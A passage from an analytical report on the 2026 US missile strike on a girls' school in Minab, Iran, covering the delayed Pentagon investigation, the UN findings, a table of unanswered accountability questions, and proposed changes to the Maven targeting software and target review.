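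The Pentagon had meanwhile opened a formal investigation, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March. It put a general from outside CENTCOM in charge. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM then "locked down" what the investigators had learned, so only a handful of officers could read it. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to supersede the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. The official said the strike needed a thorough examination by a body with no ties to the agencies involved.

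The official has a point about independence, because the DIA supplied the outdated data and its analysts would have been reviewing their own agency's work. But the third stage does not assign fault, and one of Cohen's sources said that its results could have served as evidence for the investigation. Leaving it out would do little harm only if the general's team examined the same images and intelligence. The secrecy of the interviews is harder to defend. It may have stopped witnesses from matching their stories, but CENTCOM was still bombing Iran, and a short warning about the database, without naming anyone, could have helped other commanders.

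Cohen's sources also suggest a political motive. In 2025, a third-stage assessment by the DIA contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job. This would give officials a reason to avoid another such assessment but does not prove that they acted on it.

The investigation had no independence over publication. The general reportedly submitted a report in April to CENTCOM, the command whose officers had created the coordinates. CENTCOM kept it for further examination, which the US official attributed to failures going back years. On 19 May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted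 the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July, 24 senators demanded its release in a letter (Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, *Cortez Masto, Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Report on U.S. Bombing*, 2026).

In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) summarises that story. More than three weeks after the elections, the report was still unpublished.

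After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month. The Minab case is more complicated, which could justify a longer wait for the full report but does not explain why the government has not formally accepted responsibility. The closest it has come is Cooper's testimony that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

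The UN mission published its findings in September. According to Crust News, it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and described the failure to keep the database current as worse than "mere negligence". The State Department rejected the report, saying that it lacked credibility. The mission could judge whether the building looked like a school, but access to the alerts and approvals would make a finding about what commanders knew much stronger.

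### The six questions applied to Minab

The public evidence answers parts of all six questions from the boat case, but leaves gaps in each.

| Question | Reported so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| What did the military know? | An outdated target entry, the 2019 note in an unlinked tool, and images of a school | Who had read the note, and whether anyone looked at recent images before the strike |
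| What did the system compute? | Bloomberg reportedly says that Maven recommended the site | The recommendation itself, the data behind it and the software version |
| What did the operators see? | Alerts that intelligence needed checking again | The screens, and whether an alert named this building |
| What did they do, and why? | Commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" | Names, times, written reasons and any objections |
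| Under what authority? | Commanders decide on strikes, and lawyers examine the target list | Who approved this target, and who could waive a new check |
| What followed? | The deaths, two stages of assessment, an investigation and changes to Maven | The findings, any discipline and any payment to families |

Nobody has reported whether Maven displayed a reason for recommending the site. If it had displayed "Revolutionary Guard naval facility", the explanation could have been faithful, because that was what the database contained, but it would still have been wrong about the building.

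The alerts did not prevent the strike, but a record of them would rule out the excuse that nobody had told commanders the data was old. If the commanders trusted the DIA's label without checking it, as the planners of the Belgrade bombing trusted the CIA, their approval would add almost nothing to the evidence that the building was military.

Similarly, the 2019 note helped investigators work out what had gone wrong but had not helped the people choosing targets. Keeping a record was enough for the later review, but to prevent the strike, someone would have had to connect the note to the target entry.

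A retrospective audit could have exposed the problem before the war. If 1 per cent of the buildings on the target list had become civilian, a random sample of 299 entries, as in the coastal station's audit, would very probably have included at least one of them, and recent images could have revealed the change. The same audit would be valuable now, because the true error rate is unknown and even a complete report on Minab would not establish it. US and Israeli forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first month, so an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 130 wrong targets.

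### Changes to Maven and target review

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. More than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so a change to the software can reach them much faster than new training.

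These changes address the outdated entry most directly. A program that compared the entry with recent images or business listings would have had a good chance of flagging the school. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. Unless a person copies each correction into them, a warning could sit in Maven while the wrong entry stays in another system, as happened with the 2019 note. Finishing the delayed replacement for the old database would do more to solve this problem.

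Even with better detection, a commander could still ignore what the software detects. If much of a target list is more than ten years old, alerts based on age alone will appear so often that people learn to dismiss them. Alerts about a playground or a new public entrance would be rarer and more informative. It would also be safer if a target dropped off the strike list by default when its last check expired, and returned only after a named person had looked at recent images. It is not public whether the strengthened procedures work this way. The record-keeping rule in the Senate committee's draft defence bill would help a reviewer afterwards, but would not require anyone to check an old entry.

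The software changes do not replace the staff who used to look for civilian harm. Erfan, again citing Bloomberg, reports that CENTCOM's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Civilian-harm staff could have asked for the school to go on the no-strike list or objected when commanders bypassed the alerts.

CENTCOM could test the new arrangements by adding former military buildings that are now schools or clinics to a practice target list, then counting how many of them Maven flags and how many the reviewers remove. The test should include the time pressure of a war's first day, since commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings because they were in a hurry.
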